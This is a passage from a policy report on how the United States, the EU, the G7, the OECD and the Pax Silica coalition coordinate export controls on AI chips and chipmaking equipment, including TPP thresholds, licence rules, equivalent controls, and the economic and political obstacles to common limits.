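| Small orders without a licence, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Shipments among close allies above which BIS had to receive the recipient's certification before export | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Total for most other countries, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |

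*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (Kelley Drye, 2025) describes the limit on small orders, and a summary on the legal website JD Supra describes the certification requirement. The rule also limited where trusted cloud companies could build. A company from an allied country with the broadest authorisation could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile.

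Total TPP is the best of these measures for comparing shipments of different chips, but a limit based on it has the same gaps as the underlying control. For example, a country could have bought any number of H20s without using up its limit. The total also doesn't include memory bandwidth.

A national limit is also awkward to administer. An exporter knows its own sales but not its competitors', so only BIS could keep the running total for each country. If the G7 adopted a shared limit, its members' licensing agencies would have to tell each other about approvals almost immediately, or two agencies could each approve the last available shipment. The group of close allies included only ten of the EU's 27 members, but goods move freely among all 27, so governments would have had to track chips across borders that usually have no customs checks.

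### The share of American sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips limits China's purchases relative to American purchases. The preamble gives the limit for shipments to China and Macau as 50% of the "total product shipped" to customers for use in the United States. The binding clause makes the same comparison in total processing performance (TPP).

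For a single model, counting products and counting TPP give the same limit, because every chip has the same TPP. The limits could differ if BIS let a company combine models. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 8,000 in the United States. It could send China 100,000 of the faster chips if the limit counted products, but only 75,000 if it counted TPP. The clause refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", so BIS probably intends a separate calculation for each model, but a shared international rule would need to be clearer.

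This limit is tighter than the one the Congressional Research Service reported, which was half of all the chips Nvidia produces. Under the binding text, a company that has sold 600,000 H200s for use in the United States can send at most 300,000 to China, regardless of its sales in Europe or the Gulf. China can therefore get no more than a third of the two countries' combined purchases.

The American total runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application. As American customers move to newer chips, the total for the H200 will grow more slowly and the limit will level off. The limit adjusts to the market without anyone negotiating a new number, but allies would find it hard to copy. Japan could not sensibly tie its exports to Japanese purchases of a chip that an American company sells mainly to American customers.

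Applicants must also show that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. They must describe the buyer's security and how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there. A cloud provider that receives the chips needs permission from BIS to give undisclosed users the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of models trained on those chips.

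The independent laboratory that checks each shipment can test a sample it chooses from a batch rather than every chip. The tests cover TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the amount of memory in the chip's package. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time.

The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026) notes that chips entering the United States for testing would presumably face a 25% tariff. This is probably how the government collects its 25% share of the sales. An ally that adopted the same technical conditions might not want its exporters' chips to pass through American customs.

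BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications would take 28.3 more hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes each. That seems far too low for an application with nine certifications. Still, the technical part of the application would be a good model if governments wanted a common form for chip licences. Applicants report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and the number of units sold in the United States.

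### Computing power supplied remotely

Licence data on shipments would still miss chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one, and trade statistics would show only an export to Malaysia.

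Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre can supply such companies with up to 12 million TPP without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS considers licence applications case by case.

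A data centre's owner or operator may need a licence, as well as an exporter. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that did so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those that continue without one may face future export restrictions.

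The limit may be hard to apply to a data centre with many tenants. If ten Chinese companies each rent 2 million TPP, their combined use exceeds the limit but no single company's does. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as applying to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". That may just be loose wording, but Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up computing power. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

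The rule also creates new notifications. It exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if the exporter files certain reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put instructions for these reports on its website. The reports could show the United States in fair detail where American cloud companies are installing chips in those five countries. Its allies would get that information only if BIS chose to share it.

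The measures in use do not convert easily into one another:

| Quantity | Where governments use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | EU annual report | Number and speed of chips |
| Number of chips | US notifications and licence applications | Differences in speed |
| Refusals | Wassenaar and EU notices | Sales that companies never applied for |
| Total TPP per country | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Chips below the control threshold, memory bandwidth |
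| TPP relative to US sales | January 2026 rule | Sales to all other countries |
| TPP supplied remotely | November 2026 rule | Hours of use, weaker chips |

### The OECD's inventory of raw materials restrictions

The OECD's inventory of export restrictions on industrial raw materials covers about 80 countries and 65 materials, including several that chipmakers need, with data going back to 2009. OECD staff look for measures in official gazettes and on government websites. They record each measure's country, year, legal source, type (such as an export tax, quota, ban or licensing requirement) and product, identified by its six-digit HS code.

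Because the method has stayed fairly consistent, the OECD can measure trends. It reported in 2023 that restrictions on critical raw materials had increased more than fivefold since 2009, and that about a tenth of global exports of these materials, by value, faced at least one restriction.

Even for raw materials, licensing requirements are harder to assess than taxes. A 10% tax has a predictable effect, but a licensing requirement can mean anything from a week's delay to an effective ban. China's recorded exports of gallium fell to zero in August 2023, when its licensing requirement took effect, and resumed later in the year as officials approved applications, although the requirement had not changed. Observers could see this in trade data because gallium has a fairly narrow customs code.

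The trade data would not help much with chips, because AI processors and microcontrollers share the six-digit code 8542.31. An inventory that used six-digit codes would make both look restricted. If American exports under that code fell, the cause could be a refused H200 licence or weak demand for car parts.

The OECD could fix part of this by adding fields for the control list entry, the technical parameter and its value, the destinations and the licensing policy. It could fill in most of these fields from published rules, without asking governments for confidential data. The January 2026 change to the H200 policy would appear in such a register because BIS published it, but the letter BIS sent Nvidia about the H20 in April 2025 would have appeared only after Nvidia told its investors about it. The register would be a useful public reference for exporters and would fit the OECD's usual work.

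Data on how governments decide individual license applications are confidential, and publishing only totals might not protect them. Nvidia and AMD make most of the chips that the January policy covers, and BIS had reportedly approved only ten Chinese buyers for the H200 by May 2026. A quarterly figure for approved H200 exports to China would come close to revealing Nvidia's orders. Statistical agencies usually withhold totals that depend on so few companies. The OECD could publish broad ranges after a long delay, but by then the figures would interest researchers more than licensing officers.

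### Proposals for shared licence data

No published G7 or OECD scheme requires members to notify each other of planned chip exports or refused licences, or to pool their licence data. The G7's mechanism for sharing information in a semiconductor crisis covers supply disruptions, and its sub-working group on enforcement deals with evasion of the controls on Russia. Rogowsky's proposed alliance would share licence data, but no G7 government appears to have adopted the idea.

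Sharing refusals would be a more modest start than sharing all licences. Refusals are fewer, companies lose less if details leak about a sale that never happened, and the EU has shown that governments can run such a system while each still makes its own final decisions. The G7 lacks the EU's common regulation and Commission staff, so its members would need a confidentiality agreement and someone to run the database. Taiwan would also have to take part for the system to cover the foundry that makes most of these chips.

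Members could agree to report every licence they refuse for a chip above a certain total processing performance (TPP), even if their own control lists used different limits. But a government can refuse a licence only if its law requires one. Britain, Japan and Canada did not include a TPP limit in the controls they added in 2024, so a company in one of those countries might be able to export a chip that the United States had refused to license, and its government would have no refusal to report.

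## Equivalent controls: matching national lists and smaller coalitions

Britain, Japan and Canada could each add a TPP limit to their own control lists without waiting for the OECD, the G7 or the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the limits matched the American one, they would be equivalent controls, which countries write separately but which cover the same items in similar terms. Since 2023 several groups of governments have matched their rules for chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, though apparently not for TPP.

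A common list is a single text that several governments adopt, so an agreed change to it eventually reaches all of them. Equivalent controls have no shared text, so if the United States lowers a limit, Japan's limit stays the same until Japan changes it. Under either arrangement, each government normally makes its own licensing decisions.

Equivalence is hard to check because two entries on national control lists can set the same numerical threshold and still have different effects. One country might require a licence for every destination and another only for China, or one might cover spare parts and software while the other covers only the complete machine.

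### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips. American toolmakers lost sales immediately, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still sell many competing or complementary machines. The US government needed Dutch and Japanese help most with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers, because ASML and Japan's Nikon made nearly all the advanced machines.

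Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023, according to press reports at the time. Their governments have never published it, and it may not exist as a single signed document, so any comparison has to rely on the national rules that followed.

Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and added 23 types of equipment to its control list. Eleven are for depositing thin films on wafers, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The rules don't single out China, and exporters need a licence for all destinations, but the procedure is simpler for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

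The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023. They cover fewer types of equipment, mainly ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and certain deposition tools. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, already needed a licence under a Wassenaar entry.

The Dutch entry for immersion machines depends on dedicated chuck overlay, which is the error, in nanometres, with which a machine lines up a new layer of a chip with the one below. A small error lets a factory print one fine pattern in several passes, which is how Chinese foundries can make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government set the limit at 1.50nm or less. ASML's NXT:2000i falls within that limit, but its older NXT:1980i, with an overlay of about 1.6nm, does not.

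The United States thought the older machines were still too useful to China. In its October 2023 rules, it claimed authority over immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40nm if they contained any American parts and were going to a factory that made advanced chips. It exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list, and the Netherlands added these machines to its list a year later.

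| Rule | Overlay | ASML machines it added | Who decides on a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, September 2023 | 1.50nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Netherlands |
| American, November 2023 | Over 1.50nm, up to 2.40nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced factories | United States |
| Dutch, September 2024 | Over 1.50nm, up to 2.40nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Netherlands |

After the last change, ASML said it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for the two older machines. The Netherlands had accepted the American threshold and, in return, regained the power to decide on its own company's exports. This is probably the clearest benefit that equivalent controls offer an ally, and it's a large one when the company matters as much to the national economy as ASML does. In April 2025 the Netherlands extended its controls again, to more measuring and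 inspection equipment.

The national controls still do not match completely. American rules also restrict what US citizens may do for advanced Chinese chip factories, such as servicing their machines. Japan and the Netherlands did not adopt an equivalent restriction in 2023. After American engineers had left, Dutch or Japanese engineers could therefore keep servicing machines that the factories had already bought.

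The understanding aligned controls unusually well. Three governments turned it into binding rules with technical parameters in less than eight months, mostly because together they controlled the supply. The secrecy probably helped the Dutch and Japanese governments too, since both wanted to present their rules as national decisions not aimed at China. But it also prevents other governments from joining, because they can't read the agreement. South Korea or Germany, which makes crucial optics for ASML, would have to work out the terms from three sets of national rules.

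### The American exception for countries with equivalent controls

The United States has also offered a benefit publicly to any country that matches its controls. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), along with new licence requirements for several technologies. These include:

- quantum computers, and the cooling equipment and components they need
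- certain chipmaking tools, such as some etching machines and scanning electron microscopes
- technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors
- some machines that 3D-print metal parts.

The new requirements apply worldwide, so an American company needs permission to send these items even to Britain or Japan. The exception removes that requirement if the destination has adopted an equivalent control on the same item. BIS decides which national controls qualify and publishes a table of eligible items and countries. Early versions of the table included Japan, Britain and several EU countries.

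Countries qualify for the exception item by item. Suppose an American company wants to export a quantum computer and some gate-all-around technology to a country that controls quantum computers but not the technology. The company can send the computer without a licence but needs one for the technology. If the country later adds the technology to its own list and BIS accepts the new entry, the company no longer needs that licence.

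The matching can be exact. In July 2024 *New Scientist* reported that Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had introduced export controls on quantum computers with the same thresholds. The controls start at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and combine the number of qubits with a maximum error rate. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate for a standard operation is at most one in 10,000. This maximum rises with the number of qubits, because a larger machine can be useful even if it is less accurate. The United States adopted the same scale in September 2024.

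This is in effect a common threshold, although it isn't called one, and it is more complicated than the American limits on AI chips. The governments evidently discussed it in detail before any of them published it. None of them published the reasoning, and officials would not give *New Scientist* the scientific basis for the numbers when it asked. A company can calculate whether it needs a licence, but without the reasoning it has difficulty arguing that the threshold is wrong.

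The IEC exception does not cover entry 3A090, which contains the TPP limits for AI processors. It therefore gives other countries no reason to copy those limits, since even an exact copy would not give them easier access to American AI chips. BIS could add the entry, but it would then have to rely on another government's licensing decisions when letting chips leave the United States. The risk is greater than with quantum computers, few of which are exported, because AI chips are a huge business and smugglers already move them through third countries.

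BIS used a less formal version of the same incentive in December 2024, when it extended its authority over chipmaking tools made abroad. It exempted 33 countries from the main new requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU apart from Cyprus and Malta, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption rewards allies for having their own controls, but it is less dependable than a treaty because the United States can withdraw it by changing its own regulations.

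### National lists and the EU's 2025 update

The EU has elements of both arrangements. Annex I of its dual-use regulation is a common list that binds exporters in every member state, but national authorities decide on licences. For items outside Annex I, Articles 9 and 10 let members impose their own controls and give other members a way to support those controls.

Under Article 9, a member state can require a licence for an unlisted item on grounds of public security or human rights. It must notify the European Commission and the other members, and the Commission publishes the measure. The Dutch rules on lithography machines are an example.

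Article 10 then lets another member's authorities require a licence for the same item, even if their own national list has no entry for it. They have to tell the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that raises security or human rights concerns. If a Belgian dealer wanted to export a used ASML machine, for instance, the Belgian authorities could rely on the Dutch entry to stop it. But they would have to know about the sale first, because Article 10 would not require a licence until they contacted the dealer. The two articles therefore let other members use one country's control without making it EU-wide.

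By the end of 2024, Spain, France, Italy, Germany and others had added quantum and chip technologies to their national control lists. Many of the entries overlapped, but exporters had to follow each list separately, although goods generally move freely between EU member states. In April 2025, the European Commission recommended that member states consult each other before adopting new national lists.

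The Commission made the larger change on 8 September 2025, when it adopted a new version of Annex I that took effect on 15 November. The update added quantum computers and related equipment, tools for depositing, etching and inspecting chips, some lithography equipment, and advanced computing circuits. Several of these items had not passed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block new entries.

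Under the regulation, the Commission can add items to Annex I only on the basis of commitments that member states have accepted in the international control regimes. For the items on which Wassenaar had not reached consensus, it relied on the commitments that EU member states had made there. The Commission mostly followed texts that like-minded Wassenaar members had already worked out, although the update is often called autonomous because Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted these items.

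For exporters in the EU, this replaced separate national entries with one binding list. It also brought in member states that would probably never have written such controls themselves, such as those with little chip industry. As a result, the G7 members Germany, France and Italy now share entries on quantum computers that closely resemble those of Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, though no G7 document announced this.

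### The Trade and Technology Council's export control group

The United States and the EU once had a forum that could have dealt with equivalence directly, the Trade and Technology Council. They set it up in 2021, and one of its ten working groups was on export controls. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, they agreed on principles for dual-use controls, including consulting each other, where appropriate, before introducing controls outside the multilateral regimes.

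The working group was most useful after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when officials who already knew each other had to align their controls in weeks. It achieved much less on China. The United States introduced its October 2022 chip controls alone, then negotiated over equipment with the Netherlands rather than the EU. Negotiating with the Dutch government was reasonable because it licenses ASML's exports, but this left the working group out of the most important decision in its field.

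The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and does not appear to have held a seventh. The group issued joint statements and exchanged information, but never produced a common chip definition or threshold.

Export controls came up again in the EU-US joint statement on trade of August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to avoid leakage to destinations of concern. The United States would try to make the chip exports easier once those requirements were in place. This extends the bargain in the IEC exception to AI chips, but as a political commitment with no technical content. It is also much less balanced than the Pittsburgh principles, because only the US requirements are the standard.

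### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, has taken over much of this diplomacy. Unlike the other cases, it began with a broad political text and has not yet produced matching rules.

Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025) lists them as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The declaration gives the OECD no task. The OECD attended only as a guest, along with Taiwan, Canada and the EU, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank.

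The declaration, attached in full to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), does not define a controlled chip, contains no list or threshold, and does not use the words "export control". In the closest passage, the signatories favour working together to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies, so each keeps its own policies.

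The signatories also promised to try to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this as a reversal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. As of March 2026, Carnegie found no licensing requirements attached to the promise. This makes Pax Silica easy to join, but a country can sign without changing any of its export rules.

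#### Expansion in June 2026

Several countries, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined Pax Silica in the first half of 2026. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported nine new signatories at a second summit in Washington that June, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The State Department listed ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, counted 25 signatories in total by August.

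The June summit also produced a second text, on AI regulation, which 35 countries signed. These countries favour pro-growth policies over strict rules. Some press coverage combines the two lists of signatories, which makes the coalition look larger than it is.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European companies. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews in reporting that the Commission confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. It also describes France as one of the most vocal sceptics, worried that the initiative conflicts with the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology.

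The G7 is therefore split, with three of its seven countries in the coalition from the start:

| G7 participant | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Germany | Signed June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
| EU | Signed June 2026 | Not among the first ten |
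| Canada | Guest at the launch | Not among the first ten |
| France | No signature reported; sceptical | Not among the first ten |
| Italy | No signature reported | Not among the first ten |

The EU's signature loosely covers France and Italy, but their own governments issue their export licences. Canada's absence is odd for a coalition of close American allies. Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America includes it among the criticisms he reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, along with critics' complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean still thinks it is the best placed of the groupings of its kind.

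Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, takes part in Pax Silica meetings but not in those of the G7. It has not signed Pax Silica, so its government has not made even a political commitment.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The coalition moved closer to a definition with the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. The seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

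That baseline has two categories. The first is sensitive technologies, which can be goods, software, materials, knowledge, components or the means of production. They include technologies that could give a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, to a hostile actor that stole or otherwise acquired them. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

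These definitions describe consequences, whereas a control list defines items by their measurable properties. For example, an official who wanted to block Nvidia's H20 could argue that its memory bandwidth would help China's military run AI models, while one who wanted to allow it could reply that its computing speed is too low to give a significant advantage. Both could cite the declaration without misreading it. Under entry 3A090, they would only need to look up the chip's TPP and performance density.

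Some EU governments thought the two categories too broad and wanted more objective criteria, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that summarises coverage by the Financial Times and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). These governments feared that loose definitions would give the United States too much room to press its allies into new technology restrictions. Here the allies asked for precision because a precise rule would also limit what the United States could ask of them, although technical thresholds are usually seen as something the United States wants and its allies resist.

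The two sides also disagreed over the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration wanted in the text. The Commission asked for an explanation that the EU understood it to mean artificial intelligence, and the published declaration has a footnote giving this interpretation for some participants. The Commission received permission to negotiate on 11 November, but did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony four days later. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), published on 3 December from a report dated 17 November, still lists only the original ten signatories.

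观察者网 concludes that the declaration sets out principles and ways of working but contains no unified control list or binding joint limits on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group would be the natural place to negotiate matching export controls, but nothing published so far assigns it that task. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies, again assuming that those policies remain separate.

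The State Department's most concrete plans are for enforcement. In August 2026 it invited applications to build a system called the Silicon Highway, which would start in Panama and use AI and cryptographic checks to verify cargo. The system would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. If it works, it could help inspectors find undeclared AI chips. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the department described a commitment of up to $50 million, while the public listing gave the programme's estimated funding as $0.

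### How these routes compare with the OECD and the G7

| Route | Membership | Legal force | Technical detail | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 understanding | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Through national rules | High, in the national rules | The rules, but not the understanding |
| IEC exception | Countries that BIS accepts for each item | Binding in the United States | High | The rule and the table of eligible countries |
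| EU list | 27 member states | Binding on exporters | High | The full list |
| Trade and Technology Council group | United States and EU | None | Low | Joint statements |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | None | Low | The declarations |
| OECD chip network | Up to 51 economies and the EU at a meeting | None | Moderate, for statistics | The taxonomy and national totals |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | None, except through national law | None for AI chips | Statements, but no minutes |

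The routes with high technical detail all end in binding law, partly because exporters can't follow a vague rule. A government that intends to enforce a control therefore has to specify the parameters. Ministers who only want to express a shared concern don't need them, and including a specific threshold would make their statement harder to agree on.

A large group can agree on a detailed control list. The EU list covers 27 countries and is very detailed, because the members gave up the right to write separate versions when they adopted the regulation. Neither the G7 nor Pax Silica has anything comparable. Among groups without a common legal system, the most detailed controls have come from small sets of governments that either control a product's supply, as with lithography, or have little trade to lose, as with quantum computers. AI chips fit neither description well. The leading designs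 come almost entirely from American companies, so an ally that adopted a TPP limit would mainly add a second licence requirement to exports that the United States already controls.

The OECD and the G7 do have the advantage of being more open. A company or a non-member government can read the OECD's taxonomy, see the principles behind it and suggest changes. Outsiders can see and influence very little of the work behind equivalent controls, because governments publish their national rules but not their negotiations. They have good reason to negotiate in private, since an early announcement would let buyers stockpile equipment, as Chinese companies did with lithography machines in 2023. That reason is much weaker once the rules have taken effect.

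A public register of control list entries, which the OECD could model on its raw materials inventory, would at least show where national controls already match. The G7 countries' entries for quantum computers would be nearly identical, but probably only the American entry would give a number for TPP.

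## Political, legal and economic obstacles to common thresholds

The argument for a common chip threshold assumes that controls leak when allies don't coordinate them, that leakage defeats their purpose, that governments can agree on which chips and machines are dangerous, and that the G7 or the OECD is a suitable place to do so. The evidence for leakage is fairly good, at least for chipmaking equipment. There is much less evidence that governments agree on the danger, or that either body could settle the matter. The US Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would press allies to copy American equipment controls even if they disagree with them.

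### Do uncoordinated controls leak?

"Leakage" can mean backfilling, where a foreign company legally sells China what an American company can't, or diversion, where a buyer illegally gets a controlled item, often through a third country.

Backfilling is a problem for chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers lost Chinese sales in October 2022 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still make, and the 2023 understanding closed only part of the gap. ASML can still sell China some immersion lithography machines, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. It also services machines that Chinese factories already own, which need spare parts and regular maintenance to stay accurate.

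The sponsors of the MATCH Act promise to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes" (Office of Senator Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). An entity-specific loophole exists when a control applies only to named Chinese factories, so an unnamed factory with the same owner can still buy a restricted machine.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the EU's controls "effective" on 30 November and insisted there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The EU and the American sponsors probably mean different things by "leakage". If ASML sells an older machine to China with a Dutch licence, the sale complies with European law, but the American sponsors want to prevent such sales. Both sides could sign the G7's promise to address "technology leakage" without agreeing on whether this sale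 counts.

For AI chips, the main problem is diversion. The Next Web reports that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, allegedly helped smuggle $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China through Southeast Asia. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, those servers would have contained roughly 67,000 chips, more than thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A common threshold would not have prevented this, since the chips already needed a licence. Better inspections and shared intelligence about buyers would be more useful.

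### Does leakage defeat the purpose?

An export control that some buyers evade can still work if it aims to make AI development slower and more expensive. Smugglers charge a premium, can't offer Nvidia's technical support and may lose a shipment to customs. A Chinese company that relies on them is worse off than an American company that buys directly. The alleged Super Micro scheme would be a serious enforcement failure, but it wouldn't make the control pointless.

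Leaked equipment does more damage than leaked chips, because each machine makes many chips and could keep running for decades, while a smuggled chip is outdated in a few years. An older ASML immersion machine can expose about 275 wafers an hour, or roughly 160,000 a month after some downtime. Without extreme ultraviolet light, each wafer of advanced chips might need 35 of these exposures, so one machine could do the exposures for about 4,500 finished wafers a month. If each wafer had room for 60 large processors and a third of them worked, that would yield 90,000 processors a month. This is a rough upper estimate, since Chinese factories are also short of high-bandwidth memory and other tools.

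One objection is that tighter equipment controls will push Chinese factories to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which then improve faster. The MATCH Act's sponsors try to avoid this by targeting "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that China can't build for itself. A version of the bill that the US House of Representatives (2026) received in June would have required the government to identify such equipment within 90 days, and then every year for five years. Unlike a performance threshold, this definition could stop covering a tool once a Chinese company learned to make it, even if the tool had not changed. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since losing access to a foreign tool gives Chinese companies a strong reason to learn to make it.

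### Do governments agree on what is dangerous?

Governments have agreed on detailed definitions for quantum computers and on a broad list of goods to keep from Russia, but they had little trade to lose in either case. They have more to lose by restricting AI chip sales to China, and they also disagree about how dangerous those sales are.

According to SIPRI, American controls aim to keep American technology out of China's military and to preserve the United States' technological lead. Allies can share the military aim fairly easily, but they have less reason to protect the lead because it belongs mostly to American companies, and some European governments want to depend less on those companies.

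The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, a December 2026 analysis, argues that Europe is more unified and hawkish towards China than ever before. But the EU is especially concerned about Chinese overcapacity and Chinese components in Russian weapons. Those concerns point to older, cheaper chips, while American concerns about AI point to the most powerful ones. Two governments could therefore be equally worried about China and still want very different thresholds.

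The American government is also divided. An ally that had adopted its presumption of refusal for the H200 in December 2025 would have been stricter than the United States by the end of January, because Washington had relaxed its own policy. Congress now wants tighter controls. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

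Secrecy makes these disagreements harder to resolve. The United States shares its most sensitive intelligence mainly with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which leaves out four of the G7's seven countries. The OECD's 38 members include neutral Austria and Switzerland. An American official might tell a Dutch minister that a machine helps China's military but be unable to show the evidence, and the minister would then have to defend the lost sales in parliament.

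Governments could reduce this problem by relying on public facts. Anyone can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from a datasheet, and AI companies sometimes publish how much computing power they used to train a model. But governments can't use public data alone to settle whether the limit should be 4,800 or 10,000. That depends partly on what China's military could do with the extra computing power, which is the information governments are least likely to share.

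### Who would pay for a common threshold

The cost would fall on different companies depending on what the threshold measured.

| Country | Companies exposed | Common rule that would cost them most |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | Limits on immersion lithography and servicing |
| Germany | Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics | The same limits, through lost orders from ASML |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen | Limits on deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography tools |
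| United States | Nvidia and AMD | Limits on TPP or memory bandwidth |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Few new costs if allies match existing American rules |

ASML has the most to lose from the rules now under discussion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that the investment bank JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese demand for the company's less advanced tools to dry up under the MATCH Act. ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands, so even a threshold that looks like a technical detail in Washington matters to the Dutch national economy.

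Germany is exposed indirectly because Zeiss sells its lithography optics to ASML. A Dutch licensing decision can therefore reduce Zeiss's orders even though the German government has no part in it. Trumpf, another German supplier, has less to lose because its lasers go into extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML already can't sell to China.

Japanese toolmakers have a problem similar to ASML's, since China accounted for roughly two fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. American toolmakers have already lost some of their Chinese business, so they would benefit if foreign competitors faced the same limits. The Ricketts announcement uses this argument when it promises to level the playing field for American companies.

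Nvidia can often find another buyer for chips it can't sell to China. Demand for AI chips is so high that the January 2026 policy requires exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. ASML would have more trouble finding other customers for its older machines, since China is adding far more mature chip capacity than anyone else. Governments that adopt the same rule therefore make unequal sacrifices, and the G7 has not offered in any published text to compensate the members that lose most.

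### Chinese retaliation

An ally also has to consider how China might respond. According to SIPRI, China has extended its own export controls since 2023 to cover critical minerals and the technology for processing them, first in response to American technology restrictions and later to American tariffs. It used export controls against Japan after the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan. It also restricted sales to certain European companies, citing their arms sales to Taiwan, but the restrictions came one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies accused of supplying Russia's arms industry.

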